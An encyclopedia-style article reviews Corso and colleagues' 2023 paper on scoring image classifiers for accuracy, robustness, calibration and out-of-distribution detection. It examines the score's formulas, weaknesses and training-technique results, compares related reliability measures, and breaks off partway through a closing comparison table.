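# "A Holistic Assessment of the Reliability of Machine Learning Systems" by Corso, Karamadian, Valentin, Cooper and Kochenderfer (2023)

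## Before 2023: five properties usually studied apart

*A Holistic Assessment of the Reliability of Machine Learning Systems* (2023) is a research paper about how to judge whether a machine learning model is dependable enough to use. Its authors, Anthony Corso, David Karamadian, Romeo Valentin, Mary Cooper and Mykel Kochenderfer, all of Stanford University, work with image classifiers, programs that learn from labelled pictures how to label new ones. They propose scoring each classifier on five properties together instead of on accuracy alone, and they score more than 500 models this way.

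Corso, the first author, was executive director of the Stanford Center for AI Safety when the paper came out. Kochenderfer, the senior author, directs the Stanford Intelligent Systems Laboratory, which carried out the project. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research group, funded it through a grant programme for technical research relevant to national security. CSET also hosts a summary for policymakers, *Why Improving AI Reliability Metrics May Not Lead to Reliability*.

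The team posted the paper to the preprint server arXiv in July 2023, and it seems to have stayed a preprint. Corso's *Publications* page lists it as "In Submission", but nothing on that page is newer than 2024, so the label may be out of date. The *Mykel J. Kochenderfer* page on dblp, a computer science bibliography, lists the preprint but no journal or conference version among its entries for 2023 to 2025.

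### One tumour classifier, five properties

Suppose a hospital trains a classifier to recognise tumours in medical images and a second hospital adopts it, much the same example that CSET uses. In-distribution (ID) accuracy is the share of correct answers on new images from the same source as the training data, here the first hospital's scanner. Most developers report this number, which measures how well the classifier performs at the first hospital.

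The second hospital may own a scanner from another manufacturer. The task is the same but the images look a little different, which researchers call a distribution shift. Distribution-shift (DS) robustness is how well a model keeps its accuracy under such a shift. Corso's summary of the paper (2023), written for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, gives the example of a cancer detector that may lose 20% accuracy because of slight variations in imaging procedure. Patients can also differ between hospitals. According to the National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), a report on using machine learning where failures can injure people, training tends to achieve a low overall error rate by doing worse on rare cases. A model trained at a university hospital may then be used at one that treats mostly veterans or rural patients. If cases that were rare in training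 are common there, the error rate goes up.

Adversarial robustness is how well a model maintains its accuracy when someone slightly alters an image to cause a mistake. CSET acknowledges that this matters less for medical scans than for uses such as content moderation, where people posting images have a motive to fool the filter.

Calibration is how closely a model's confidence matches how often it is right. Among images to which the classifier assigns less than a 1% chance of a tumour, fewer than 1% should contain one. An accurate classifier can still give badly wrong probabilities, which is a problem for a doctor who uses them to decide which scans need a second look.

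Finally, a patient may have a type of tumour that was absent from the training data. Unlike with a new scanner, the right label may not be among those the classifier can assign, so the best available response is to flag the image and leave it to a person. Detecting such images is called out-of-distribution (OOD) detection.

Corso and colleagues derived the five properties from requirements common to several official documents: a US Defense Department directive on autonomous weapons, the European Commission's 2021 proposal for an AI Act, a 2020 US executive order on trustworthy AI in government, and guidance from the OECD and the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Some of these requirements fall to organisations, such as choosing the right objective, auditing the system and making somebody accountable. Ordinary engineering safeguards handle others, such as data privacy.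 The rest, they argue, depend on properties of the model itself. Accurate outputs require ID accuracy, generalising to new conditions requires DS robustness, and security against manipulation requires adversarial robustness. To "fail gracefully", a system needs both calibration and OOD detection, because the model has to signal its uncertainty before anything else can intervene.

This sorting is reasonable, but others are possible. Corso et al. list freedom from bias as a requirement, but none of the five properties is dedicated to it, and they acknowledge that their metrics do not adequately cover fairness, interpretability or privacy. Official definitions are also loose. NIST defines reliability partly as the ability to "perform as required", which, as CSET points out, leaves open what is required and in which circumstances. The five properties are one way to turn such phrases into things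 a laboratory can measure.

### What earlier research led people to expect

Researchers had worked on all five properties for years, but mostly one at a time, and often without measuring how improving one affected the others. The earlier studies that did connect them supported three different expectations.

Miller and colleagues (2021) described a pattern they called "accuracy on the line". On a chart of many models' ordinary accuracy against their accuracy on shifted data, the points often fall close to a straight line. If this held everywhere, the classifier that did best at the first hospital would also do best at the second, so the second hospital would not need its own test. One measurement would largely serve for both ID accuracy and accuracy under shift. The pattern gives no particular reason to expect anything about the other three properties. It also has exceptions, one of which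 affects the running example. Corso and colleagues saw clear linear trends in their wildlife and satellite images but much more scatter in their cancer images, as Miller's group had before them.

Several studies of adversarial attacks, among them Tsipras and colleagues (2019), examined how accuracy under attack relates to ordinary accuracy and raised the possibility that a model must give up some of one to gain the other. For example, faint textures in a scan may help a classifier tell tumours from healthy tissue, but an attacker can erase or fake them with tiny changes to the image. A classifier that ignores these textures is harder to fool but has less information to use. If ID accuracy and adversarial robustness do conflict in this way, no model can be best on every property, and anyone who combines the properties into a single score has to decide how much weight to give each.

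D'Amour and colleagues (2020) argued that modern models are underspecified, meaning that the training task does not determine which model results. Even nearly identical training procedures can produce models that perform equally well on the ordinary test but differ in robustness. Two versions of the tumour classifier might be equally accurate at the first hospital, one because it responds to the shape of cells and the other because it responds partly to the colour of that hospital's stain. Nobody would notice the difference until the classifier was moved to another hospital. This implies that a good score on one of the five properties puts little constraint on the others. Improving one need not worsen another, which is encouraging for anyone who wants a model that is good at all five, but a property that nobody measured could take almost any value.

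Underspecification and accuracy on the line can both hold. Models that range from poor to excellent can follow a line overall, even if models of equal accuracy differ widely. How useful the line is depends on how tightly the models cluster around it, and finding that out requires measuring all the properties on the same models. Corso et al. did this and interpreted their results as support for underspecification.

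Some earlier work had already studied several of these properties together. In *RobustBench* (2020), Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues set up a public leaderboard that ranks image classifiers by their accuracy under a standard set of four attacks, with more than 120 evaluations. They also used the collected models to study how resistance to attack relates to distribution shift, calibration, OOD detection, fairness and the leakage of private data. They found that the attack-resistant models were markedly underconfident, which made their calibration worse and adds to the worry about trade-offs. An underconfident tumour classifier, for example, might report 70% confidence on answers that are right 90% of the time.

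RobustBench still mainly ranks models by how well they resist attacks on standard research collections of everyday images, and it covers the other properties only incidentally. Progress in resisting attacks has been slow. In March 2021, the leading model for CIFAR-10, a collection of small images in ten categories, was about 67% accurate under attack, compared with 92% on unaltered images. Four years later, the National Academies reported that accuracy under attack on the benchmark had not risen much above 70%. By 2022, a Stanford project called Holistic Evaluation of Language Models had begun to report accuracy, calibration, robustness and several other qualities side by side. No comparison this broad existed for image models on tasks of practical importance.

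### A component and the system around it

The paper is somewhat unusual for Kochenderfer. According to his Stanford profile, he came to the university from MIT Lincoln Laboratory, where his early work on aircraft collision avoidance led to a programme called ACAS X. In that field, a classifier's accuracy on camera images matters only so far as it affects whether two aircraft collide.

Much of his validation research is therefore about finding failures of whole systems. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2021), with Kochenderfer as senior author, reviews such methods. Engineers run the complete system in a simulator and search for disturbances, such as a sensor error or a sudden turn by another aircraft, that end in an accident. Stanford AI Lab's *Black Box Safety Validation* explains how to treat this search as an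 optimisation problem. Each sequence of disturbances X gets a cost c(X), which can measure how close the system came to breaking its safety rule, and an algorithm looks for the sequence with the lowest cost. To find the most likely failure, an engineer can set the cost of any sequence that ends in failure to −p(X), where p(X) is the probability of that sequence, so that the most likely failure has the lowest cost. In practice it may be easier to minimise c(X) − λp(X), where λ sets how heavily probability counts.

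*Algorithms for Validation*, a textbook by Kochenderfer, Katz, Corso and Robert Moss, covers these methods as well as ways to estimate how often a system will fail, calculate which states it can reach, and monitor it in operation. A free PDF was in circulation by 2025, when a speaker at JuliaCon (2025), a programming conference, used the book's algorithms to stress-test a collision avoidance system for two aircraft. A bookseller listed the e-book for release on 10 November 2026.

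The 2023 paper, by contrast, scores a component. A missed tumour harms the patient if nobody else catches it, which depends on whether a radiologist also reads the scan, how much the radiologist trusts the software, and what happens to the images it flags. Corso and colleagues write that safety and security are features of the complete system in its social and technical setting, and that it is difficult to draw general conclusions about the safety of AI without that setting. *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (2021), from a different group, had earlier offered a method for scoring components and warned against studying safety apart from the application. That method accounts for some of the setting by weighting test results according to how often each kind of input occurs in use, so a weakness that affects one scan in a million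 counts for less than one that affects every tenth scan.

The authors also set no pass mark for any of the five properties, because tolerable failure rates differ too much between uses. In aviation the requirement can be as low as 10⁻⁹ failures per hour, or one in about 114,000 years of continuous operation. In some medical settings people accept far higher rates, because the alternative is risky too. Accuracy is also measured per prediction, while a requirement like aviation's is measured per hour. A classifier that is 99% accurate and handles one image per second makes about 36 mistakes an hour, and how many of those count as failures depends on what the rest of the system does with them. Scores can therefore show which of two tumour classifiers is better, but not whether either is good enough for the second hospital. The authors suggest realistic "challenge problems", in which researchers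 design an entire system around a machine learning component and use the design to work out how good the component has to be.

The National Academies took a similar position in 2025. They found that most machine learning evaluations still test components, usually for accuracy alone, and that the trade-offs among other qualities are poorly understood. That is a fair argument for measuring five properties. But they found an even larger gap in methods for evaluating complete systems where people use them, and they concluded that general performance metrics are usually not enough to establish safety. Some component tests also rest on assumptions that nobody can check in advance. For instance, a test of OOD detection is informative only if its unusual inputs resemble the ones the system will encounter later.

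To make up for the missing pass mark, they divide a system's work into scenarios and set an accuracy target for each component in each scenario, with stricter targets where a mistake would do more harm. The targets also depend on the cost of collecting more training data and on how easily the rest of the system can catch the component's errors.

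## July 2023: how the paper turns five measurements into one score

Corso and colleagues score each of the five properties so that higher is better and 1 should be the maximum, then average them into a holistic reliability (HR) score. They do this on three image tasks from WILDS, a public collection of datasets whose test data differ from the training data for real-world reasons. In iWildCam, a classifier identifies the animal in a photo from an automatic camera, choosing among 182 labels, and the test photos come from cameras that supplied no training photos. In FMoW, a classifier trained only on images from before 2013 assigns one of 62 land uses to a satellite image. In Camelyon17, which is close to the running example of the tumour classifier, a model decides whether a patch of lymph node tissue contains breast cancer. It is trained on slides from three hospitals and tested on slides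 from two others.

### Accuracy and the two ratios

ID accuracy serves as its own score. The team measures it on 1,024 images from the same source as the training data and counts how often the model's first choice of label is right. On Camelyon17, every model was more than 70% accurate, so the raw figures would have bunched together near the top of the scale. The team therefore stretches the range from 0.7 to 1 until it covers 0 to 1:

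ID score on Camelyon17 = (ID accuracy − 0.7) / 0.3

A model with 90% accuracy scores 0.67 and one with 95% scores 0.83. This makes differences easier to see, but it also makes a percentage point of accuracy count more than three times as much on this task as on the other two.

For DS robustness, the team compares accuracy on shifted data with ID accuracy:

DS robustness = average over three shifts of (accuracy on shifted data / ID accuracy)

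Two of the shifts come from WILDS, whose validation and test sets each differ from the training data in a different way (other cameras, later years or another hospital). The third is synthetic and applies standard image corruptions at strength 1. A ratio of 1 means that the model loses no accuracy. The division separates robustness from overall performance. Without it, a model that is more accurate everywhere would look more robust even if it lost the same share of its accuracy.

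Testing one shift would have taken less work, but robustness to one shift did not reliably predict robustness to another. Accuracy under each shift tracked in-distribution accuracy more closely than it tracked accuracy under the other shifts. Corso et al. average the three ratios instead of taking the worst because they say they want the highest-scoring models to do well on all three. The minimum would have suited that aim better, since a model can have a high average and still do badly on one shift. Ratios of 1, 1 and 0.4 average 0.8, and so do three ratios of 0.8, though most hospitals would prefer the second model.

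Adversarial robustness is a ratio too:

Adversarial robustness = accuracy under attack / ID accuracy

The attacks are the four in AutoAttack, which RobustBench also uses. Two follow the model's gradients, which indicate how to change each pixel to increase the error, and set their step size automatically. The third looks for the smallest change that alters the model's answer. The fourth searches at random and needs no access to the model's inner workings. Colour values in a digital image run from 0 to 255, and an attack may change each one by at most 3, a limit written as 3/255. The team attacks only ordinary images, to keep the effect of the attack separate from the effect of a shift.

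Attacks take a lot of computation, and the team runs them on only 128 images per model. If a model's true accuracy under attack is 20%, a sample of that size will usually give an estimate between 13% and 27%. For an ID accuracy of 80% measured on 1,024 images, the range is about 78% to 82%. A gap of a few points between two models' accuracy under attack could therefore easily be due to chance.

### Confidence and unfamiliar inputs

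To measure calibration, the team uses the expected calibration error (ECE). The calculation sorts predictions into groups of similar confidence, finds the gap between average confidence and actual accuracy in each group, and averages the gaps, with larger groups counting for more. The team computes the ECE on the ordinary data and on each of the three shifted datasets, and converts the average into a score:

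Calibration score = 1 − (average ECE over the four datasets) / 0.5

Shifted data matter for the calibration score because a model's confidence should still match its accuracy when accuracy drops, and calibration often got worse under shift. The 0.5 is the ECE in an especially bad case, a two-class model that is right half the time but always reports 100% confidence. Dividing by 0.5 doubles the weight of each point of calibration error, so cutting the average ECE by 5 percentage points raises the calibration score by 0.1. On the two tasks without the stretch, it takes 10 more points of accuracy to raise the ID score by the same amount.

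To test OOD detection, the team uses images that the model was not built to handle. These come from the other two tasks, from another WILDS dataset called RxRx1, which contains cell microscopy, and from random noise. The Camelyon17 cancer model therefore has to distinguish tissue slides from wildlife photos, satellite images, cultured cells and random noise. These are easier to detect than a rare tumour on an otherwise normal slide, and the team acknowledges that they may not be the inputs a user would want to flag.

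A detector gives each image a number, and a user would normally choose a threshold above which to raise an alarm. The right threshold depends on how many false alarms the user will tolerate. The AUROC avoids that choice. It is the probability that the detector ranks a random outside image above a random ordinary one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The team averages it over four detectors:

OOD detection score = average AUROC of the four detectors

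The simplest detector, max softmax, uses low confidence in the top label as a sign that an image is OOD. Max logit uses the raw output behind that confidence, the energy method combines the raw outputs for all labels, and ODIN measures confidence again after slightly altering the image. Corso and colleagues average the four detectors' results on the hypothesis that a model that does well with several detectors has learned features that suit OOD detection in general. Across the models, the energy and ODIN results were only weakly related (R² of 0.18), but the energy and max logit results were almost interchangeable (0.96), so averaging all four comes close to counting one measurement twice.

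### One invented model, worked through

The HR score is a weighted average of the five scores. Corso and colleagues write that the application should determine the weights, but they weight each property at 0.2 in all their experiments. The table shows the calculation for an invented model.

| Property | Measurements | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| ID accuracy | 0.80 | none | 0.80 |
| DS robustness | shifted accuracies 0.72, 0.60, 0.68 | 0.667 / 0.80 | 0.83 |
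| Adversarial robustness | accuracy under attack 0.20 | 0.20 / 0.80 | 0.25 |
| Calibration | ECE 0.04 (ID), 0.08, 0.16, 0.12 | 1 − 0.10 / 0.5 | 0.80 |
| OOD detection | AUROCs 0.90, 0.85, 0.80, 0.75 | average | 0.825 |
| HR score | | average of the five scores | 0.70 |

Four of the five scores are at least 0.80, and the low total is almost entirely due to the fifth, robustness to attacks. If nobody has a motive to attack the system, a user could drop that property and weight the other four equally, which gives 0.81. A model that scored 0.70 on everything would have the same HR score as the one in the table but would suit quite different uses.

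The paper defines its scores as lying between 0 and 1, but they can fall outside that range. If the second hospital's slides are easier and the model gets 88% of them right, its ratio for that shift is 0.88 / 0.80 = 1.1, and the excess can offset a loss on another shift. The calibration score can also be negative, though a model bad enough to cause this would be unusual. A wildlife classifier that is right 10% of the time and 90% confident has an ECE of 0.8, and if that is also its average over the four datasets, its calibration score is −0.6.

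Dividing by ID accuracy can also lower a model's score when the model improves. Suppose further training raises the invented model's ID accuracy from 0.80 to 0.90 and changes none of the other measurements. Its HR score falls from 0.702 to 0.698 because ID accuracy is the denominator of both ratios. In practice, accuracy under shift usually rises along with ID accuracy, so the effect will rarely be this clear. The shared denominator can also produce correlations between scores that are unrelated to how the models behave.

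### A model that ignores its input

A model can get a high HR score without using its input. Suppose a task has two equally common classes, and a model gives every image the same answer with 50% confidence. It is right half the time, so its ID accuracy is 0.5. Its accuracy on shifted data is also 0.5 if the classes stay balanced, and attacks cannot change its answer because the answer does not depend on the image. Both ratios are therefore 1. Its confidence matches its accuracy exactly, so its calibration score is 1, and its OOD detection is at chance, 0.5. Its HR score is (0.5 + 1 + 1 + 1 + 0.5) / 5 = 0.80, higher than the 0.70 of the useful model in the table.

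With k equally common classes, a model of this kind scores 0.70 + 0.2/k, so adding classes never brings its score below 0.70. Even with 182 classes, it would match the useful model.

Corso et al. can fairly reply that they never had to score a model like this. The models in their study had learned their tasks, and on Camelyon17, the only dataset with two classes, the stretched accuracy scale would have lowered the score of a model that guessed. There, an accuracy of 0.5 becomes −0.67, which lowers the constant model's score to 0.57. The useful model would get 0.61 if the ratios still used its unstretched accuracy. The paper also reports the five scores separately, so readers could see that a model was guessing, and it describes the HR score as "not comprehensive" and as one more tool for evaluation. Changing the weights can also put the useful model ahead in the two-class case, either by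 giving ID accuracy a weight of about 0.4 or by leaving out attacks.

Most of the trouble in this case comes from the ratios, which give full marks to a model with no accuracy to lose. The average also lets a strong property make up for a weak one, but multiplying the five scores instead would still put the constant model ahead of the useful one (0.25 to 0.11), as would taking the lowest score (0.5 to 0.25). If plain accuracy on shifted and attacked images replaced the ratios, the useful model would win by 0.66 to 0.60. However, general skill would then count three times, which Corso and colleagues wanted to avoid.

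Averaging is useful for comparing hundreds of models because it gives one number per model, with weights that are easy to inspect and change. Equal weights don't necessarily give the properties equal influence, though, because each property's influence also depends on how its formula stretches the scale. An average also poorly reflects rare, serious mistakes. An error that occurs on one image in a thousand would appear about once among the 1,024 test images, and a missed tumour lowers the accuracy figure by the same amount as a false alarm.

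### Other ways to combine the measurements

In *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, Yi Dong, Wei Huang and colleagues multiply instead. They summarise their approach as reliability = generalisability × robustness, where generalisability is how well a model handles a new input and robustness is how well it handles small variations around that input. A model that scores close to zero on either factor therefore scores close to zero overall. They point out that a classifier that always answers "dog" is perfectly robust but unreliable, so they count robustness only when the stable answer is correct.

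The equation simplifies a more careful calculation. The method divides the possible inputs into small cells, estimates the model's error rate in each, and averages these rates, weighted as usual by how often each cell's inputs occur in use. The result is the probability that the model misclassifies a random input. That is easier to interpret than an HR score of 0.70, and engineers can compare it with a requirement for the whole system. Working cell by cell also avoids an error that can arise from multiplying overall averages. In *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, a review of reliability methods, Pan, Hong and Xie (2026) warn against multiplying the reliabilities of a system's components without evidence that they fail independently. A similar problem arises with the properties of one model. If a model is least robust on the images it is most likely to misclassify, multiplying its average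 accuracy by its average robustness will give the wrong result.

Dong and colleagues used their measure to evaluate adversarial training, in which a model trains on images altered to fool it. On CIFAR-10, this raised the ordinary test error from 8.5% to 16.3%, but the estimated probability of misclassification fell because the model handled small variations much better. On a wheeled robot that recognises traffic signs, average precision dropped from 0.98 to about 0.81, and this loss may have outweighed the gain in robustness. The measure combines both effects into a single probability, so nobody has to choose weights for them. But it relies on strong assumptions, including that the available data represent real use and that all inputs in a cell share one correct label. It also leaves out calibration and OOD detection.

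*Beyond Hallucinations* (Salla, Saravanan and Kota, 2026) averages three scores for language models: calibration, the share of accuracy that survives altered questions, and how well uncertainty separates right answers from wrong ones. It rescales the AUROC so that random guessing scores 0 instead of 0.5, which would also make sense for the HR score. Its calibration scale is more questionable, because the model with the largest error of the ten always scores 0. Falcon-7B therefore scores 0 with an ECE of 0.062, which would score 0.88 on the scale of Corso and colleagues. The table also gives Falcon-7B a total of 0.52, although its three scores average 0.31, and the totals for the next two models from the bottom have similar discrepancies.

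The recent work most similar to the HR score is about AI agents, which use software tools to carry out tasks. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) define twelve metrics in four groups: consistency, robustness, predictability and safety. They tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on two benchmarks: GAIA, with 165 tasks for a general assistant, and a checked set of 26 airline customer service tasks from τ-bench. Each agent attempted every task five times under normal conditions. They also reworded the instructions, changed data formats and made tools fail at random.

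Rabanser and colleagues measure robustness much as Corso and colleagues do, dividing accuracy under changed conditions by normal accuracy. They cap each ratio at 1, so an agent gets no extra credit if the changed conditions are easier. The cap would not lower the constant classifier's score, but two other choices address the same weakness. First, they report accuracy separately from the reliability score, so an agent that fails every task in the same way can count as highly consistent without anyone thinking it is capable. Second, they measure predictability with the Brier score, which is based on the squared difference between confidence and outcome, instead of calibration error alone. Constant 50% confidence on a two-class task would get 0.75, not 1.

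They also leave safety out of the overall average and treat it as a separate constraint, because an average would barely penalize an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe the other 1%. Their safety score has a milder form of the same problem, since it is 1 minus the probability of a violation times its average severity. An agent with violations of the highest severity (1.0) in 1% of tasks scores 0.99, and so does an agent with violations of low severity (0.25) in 4% of tasks. The team also reports frequency and severity separately, and a user would need both to tell these agents apart.

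Over 24 months of model releases, overall reliability improved only slightly, with moderate gains on τ-bench and hardly any on GAIA. The separate metrics are more informative. Calibration improved noticeably and recent models broke fewer safety rules, but agents that could solve a task still often failed when they tried it again. Their ability to tell their successes from their failures generally improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where some of the newest models did worse, which calibration scores alone would not have shown.

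In September 2026, Pan and colleagues added two more dimensions for systems that act on the outside world or retain memory. Recoverability is whether people can detect, stop and reverse a failure, and governability is whether they can audit and constrain the system's decisions over time. Neither has a counterpart in the HR score, which covers single predictions on still images.

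## What each training technique did to the scores of 521 models

Corso and colleagues wanted practical tasks with real distribution shifts, and hundreds of models trained on WILDS were already public. Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *WILDS*, give the average accuracy of ordinary baseline models on each task:

| Task | Training data | Validation shift | Test shift | Accuracy: ID, validation, test |
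|---|---|---|---|---|
| iWildCam | 243 cameras | 32 other cameras | 48 other cameras | 75.7%, 62.7%, 71.6% |
| FMoW | images from 2002–2013 | 2013–2016 | 2016–2018 | 59.7%, 59.5%, 53.0% |
| Camelyon17 | three hospitals | a fourth hospital | a fifth hospital | 93.2%, 84.9%, 70.3% |

In iWildCam, lighting, vegetation and the mix of species differ from camera to camera. About a third of the photos show no animal, and "empty" is one of the labels. Koh and colleagues therefore prefer the macro F1 score, which gives rare species as much weight as common ones. It falls from 47.0 on familiar cameras to 31.0 on the test cameras, a ratio of 0.66. Corso et al. use plain accuracy, for which the ratio is 0.95, so their DS robustness score is a poor measure of performance on rare animals.

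Averages hide a similar problem in FMoW. Overall accuracy drops by less than 7 points between the earlier and the latest images, but accuracy for Africa drops from 69.1% to 32.3%. A user mapping land use in Africa would learn little from the overall ratio of 0.89.

The Camelyon17 slides come from five Dutch hospitals, which differ mainly in how they stain tissue. Koh and colleagues chose the test hospital because its slides look the most distinctive. Accuracy there depends heavily on the random seed, with a standard deviation of 6.4 percentage points across ten models that differed in nothing else. But a single shift makes up a fifteenth of the HR score, so this variation moves the total by only about 0.005.

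Researchers still use these tasks. *Feed Two Birds with One Scone* (2025) tests a fine-tuning method on iWildCam and FMoW, and *Target-Agnostic Calibration under Distribution Shift with Frequency-Aware Gradient Rectification* (2025) uses all three to study calibration.

### Comparing the best with the best

Of the 521 models, 234 came with WILDS. Some are from the original release, and others are from *Extending the WILDS Benchmark for Unsupervised Adaptation* (Sagawa, Koh and colleagues, 2021), an update that added unlabelled images. Each combination of method and task has 3 to 10 models that differ only in random seed, so there are far fewer than 521 distinct designs.

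Corso and colleagues trained the other 287 themselves. Tuning each one would have taken too much computation, so they drew settings such as the learning rate at random. They kept all the models, including those with poor settings, so they focus on the best models in each group. They measure a technique's gain as the highest HR score in its group minus the highest HR score among the baselines. Averaged over the three tasks, the gain was 0.12 for ensembles and about 0.08 each for data augmentation and fine-tuning.

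The HR score is an average of five scores, so a small gain in it can reflect a large change in one of them. A gain of 0.08 means the five scores rose by a total of 0.4. All five could have risen by 0.08, or one could have risen by 0.4 while the others stayed the same. Cutting the average ECE from 0.25 to 0.05 would raise the HR score by 0.08 on its own.

Comparing the best models makes sense when many have poor settings, but it favours large groups. If HR scores follow a bell curve, the best of 10 models will on average be about 1.5 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of 50 about 2.2. With a standard deviation of 0.04, a group of 50 would beat a group of 10 by about 0.03 even if the technique did nothing. The fine-tuned group covers four kinds of pre-training and several architectures and sizes, while the baselines are a few models trained in much the same way. Comparing equal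 numbers of models from each group would have removed the advantage of group size.

The Camelyon17 baselines were also less accurate on ID data than they could have been. Koh and colleagues chose the settings and stopping points by accuracy at the validation hospital. When they chose by accuracy on ID images instead, ID accuracy rose from 93.2% to 98.7%. On the stretched scale for this task, that difference adds 0.18 to the ID score and almost 0.04 to the HR score, not counting any change in the two ratios. Some of a technique's apparent gain on Camelyon17 could therefore come from a different stopping rule.

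### Temperature scaling and ensembles

Temperature scaling divides a classifier's raw outputs by a single number T before the classifier converts them into probabilities. The team chose the T that made the probabilities best fit the ID validation images. Suppose the tumour classifier gives raw outputs of 4 for "tumour" and 0 for "healthy", which corresponds to 98% confidence in "tumour". With T = 2, the outputs become 2 and 0, and confidence falls to 88%.

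Temperature scaling doesn't change which label has the highest output, so accuracy stays the same on ordinary and shifted data. It nearly always improved calibration, though less on Camelyon17, and had no strong effect on adversarial robustness or OOD detection. It can therefore be added to almost any other technique with little downside.

Each ensemble in the study is a weighted combination of the raw outputs of up to five WILDS models. Combining models helps most when they make different mistakes. Corso et al. cite earlier work in which combining two very different models, each about 76% accurate on ImageNet photos, raised accuracy by 7%. In their own experiments, ensembles improved every score on FMoW and Camelyon17, and every score except OOD detection on iWildCam. In their summary of findings, they apply this exception to ensembles in general, but the results in their appendix show it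 only on iWildCam.

Some of the 0.12 gain probably didn't come from combining models. For each ensemble, the team built 50 candidates at random and kept the one with the lowest loss on the ID validation images. The team also fitted the weights on these images, which recalibrates the result. Multiplying a single model's raw outputs by a weight w is the same as temperature scaling with T = 1/w, and even the one-model "ensembles" were better calibrated than the baselines. Ensembles can also inherit the benefits of augmentation or unlabelled data, because the WILDS collection includes models trained with those techniques.

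Camelyon17 may have a further overlap, because WILDS has no ID test set for it. The ID scores presumably come from the same pool of validation images that the team used to choose and weight the ensembles. The resulting bias should be small, since there were at most five weights to fit.

Comparing larger ensembles with one-model ensembles is a better way to judge the value of combining models, because both went through the same selection and recalibration. On FMoW, most scores kept rising as the number of models grew. On iWildCam, the gains levelled off, and five models did little better than four. On Camelyon17, five models did worse than fewer, and the authors write that this task benefited most from selecting the best model.

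### Changing the training images

Data augmentation adds altered copies of the training images so that a model learns to ignore the alterations. RandAugment applies a random series of changes, such as rotations and shifts in colour or contrast. AugMix layers several simple changes and penalises the model if its predictions differ between versions of the same image. The best augmented models improved most in calibration. The gains were broad on iWildCam and Camelyon17 but more modest on FMoW.

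It is less clear whether augmentation raised ID accuracy. In their results section, Corso and colleagues write that the best models improved on all five metrics, but in their discussion they exclude ID accuracy from the improvements. The effect may depend on the task. In the experiments of Sagawa and colleagues, augmentation raised ID accuracy on Camelyon17 from 85.8% to 90.6%, while the ID macro F1 score on iWildCam rose only from 46.7 to 47.0, well within the variation between seeds.

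Sagawa and colleagues also saw accuracy at the Camelyon17 test hospital rise from 70.8% to 82.0% with augmentation that included random colour changes, which resemble differences in staining. The augmentation may have worked so well because it happened to imitate this particular shift, so it might help less at a hospital whose scanner differs in some other way.

In the paper, the largest gains from augmentation are in calibration, and ensembles improved at least four scores. According to the article on CSET's website, however, augmentation affected robustness to shifted data but did not clearly improve calibration or OOD detection, and almost all the techniques improved only one metric at a time. The article may be describing typical models and the paper the best ones. The paper is the better guide because it plots the individual models, and the article on its own is misleading about augmentation.

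Adversarial training instead uses images altered to fool the model. Finding the alterations usually took ten rounds of computation per batch, which made training about ten times slower. The team varied the attack strength from 1/255 to 8/255, a range that includes the 3/255 used in the test.

No technique other than adversarial training consistently produced large gains in adversarial robustness. Its gains were large on iWildCam and FMoW but small on Camelyon17, where the baselines were already more robust to attacks. Corso et al. suspect that models with more classes are easier to fool because a small change can push an image across more boundaries. According to their discussion, adversarial training always reduced ID accuracy and DS robustness on iWildCam, but in their results section they describe a slight loss of ID accuracy and a loss of DS robustness "in the worst case".

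### Unlabelled images and subgroup labels

Hospitals accumulate many slides that no pathologist has labelled, and Sagawa and colleagues tested several ways to use them. In self-training, a model labels the new images and then trains on those labels. Other methods train the model to represent images from different places in similar ways. With SwAV, the model learns general visual features from the unlabelled images before it trains on the labelled ones.

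Corso and colleagues scored these models on all five properties, and the results varied by task. Every method improved distribution-shift robustness on FMoW. On Camelyon17, the main gain was in calibration, and SwAV did especially well. On iWildCam, distribution-shift robustness and calibration improved slightly.

These comparisons mix two techniques, because all the image models that used unlabelled data also used augmentation, while the paper's baselines did not. The figures from Sagawa and colleagues separate the two. At the Camelyon17 test hospital, accuracy was 70.8% with ordinary training, 82.0% with augmentation and 91.4% with augmentation and SwAV, so augmentation alone accounts for slightly more than half of the total gain. On iWildCam, no method that used unlabelled images beat augmentation alone on the test cameras.

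The unlabelled Camelyon17 images also came from the test hospital. This is realistic for a hospital that can collect its own slides before it starts using the classifier. But the DS robustness of models trained with these images measures how well they adapt to a known hospital, whereas the baselines were tested on a hospital that was absent from their training data.

The last group of techniques uses labels that record where each training image came from, such as its hospital or camera. GroupDRO trains the model to do well on whichever subgroup it currently handles worst. CORAL aligns the statistics of the model's internal features across subgroups, and invariant risk minimisation (IRM) is designed to find features that predict the label equally well in all of them. All three are meant to improve performance under shift, but none consistently raised DS robustness, and as a group they did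 not improve the HR score. Corso et al. found a small improvement in calibration on iWildCam and little effect elsewhere, although their discussion describes the benefit as more general.

Koh and colleagues had already obtained similar results. At the Camelyon17 test hospital, ordinary training averaged 70.3% accuracy, compared with 68.4% for GroupDRO, 64.2% for IRM and 59.5% for CORAL. Of the penalty strengths they tried for CORAL and IRM on this task, the weakest worked best for both. Better settings may exist, and Corso and colleagues caution that a lack of improvement in their study does not prove that a method is ineffective.

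### Fine-tuning, and four accounts of it

For fine-tuning, the team took models already trained on other images, kept most of their layers fixed and trained the rest on each task for up to five epochs (passes through the data). They compared four kinds of pre-training. Supervised models had learned to label ImageNet photos, SWAG models to predict the hashtags of Instagram images, CLIP models to match pictures with text, and masked autoencoders (MAE) to fill in hidden parts of an image.

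On iWildCam, all four kinds substantially improved DS robustness, calibration and OOD detection, and raised the HR score by more than 0.1. MAE most reliably gave the highest DS robustness. Model size mattered less. Larger models did slightly better on iWildCam and FMoW but worse on Camelyon17. Among the architectures, only ViT and ConvNeXt significantly improved DS robustness on FMoW and Camelyon17.

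The paper and its summaries disagree about which scores improved:

| Account | Task | Reported effect of fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Paper, main results | iWildCam | Large gains in DS robustness, calibration and OOD detection |
| Paper, appendix | FMoW and Camelyon17 | Gains in everything except adversarial robustness, which fell sharply on Camelyon17 |
| CSET article | not specified | Gains in all reliability metrics, with a small loss of ID accuracy |
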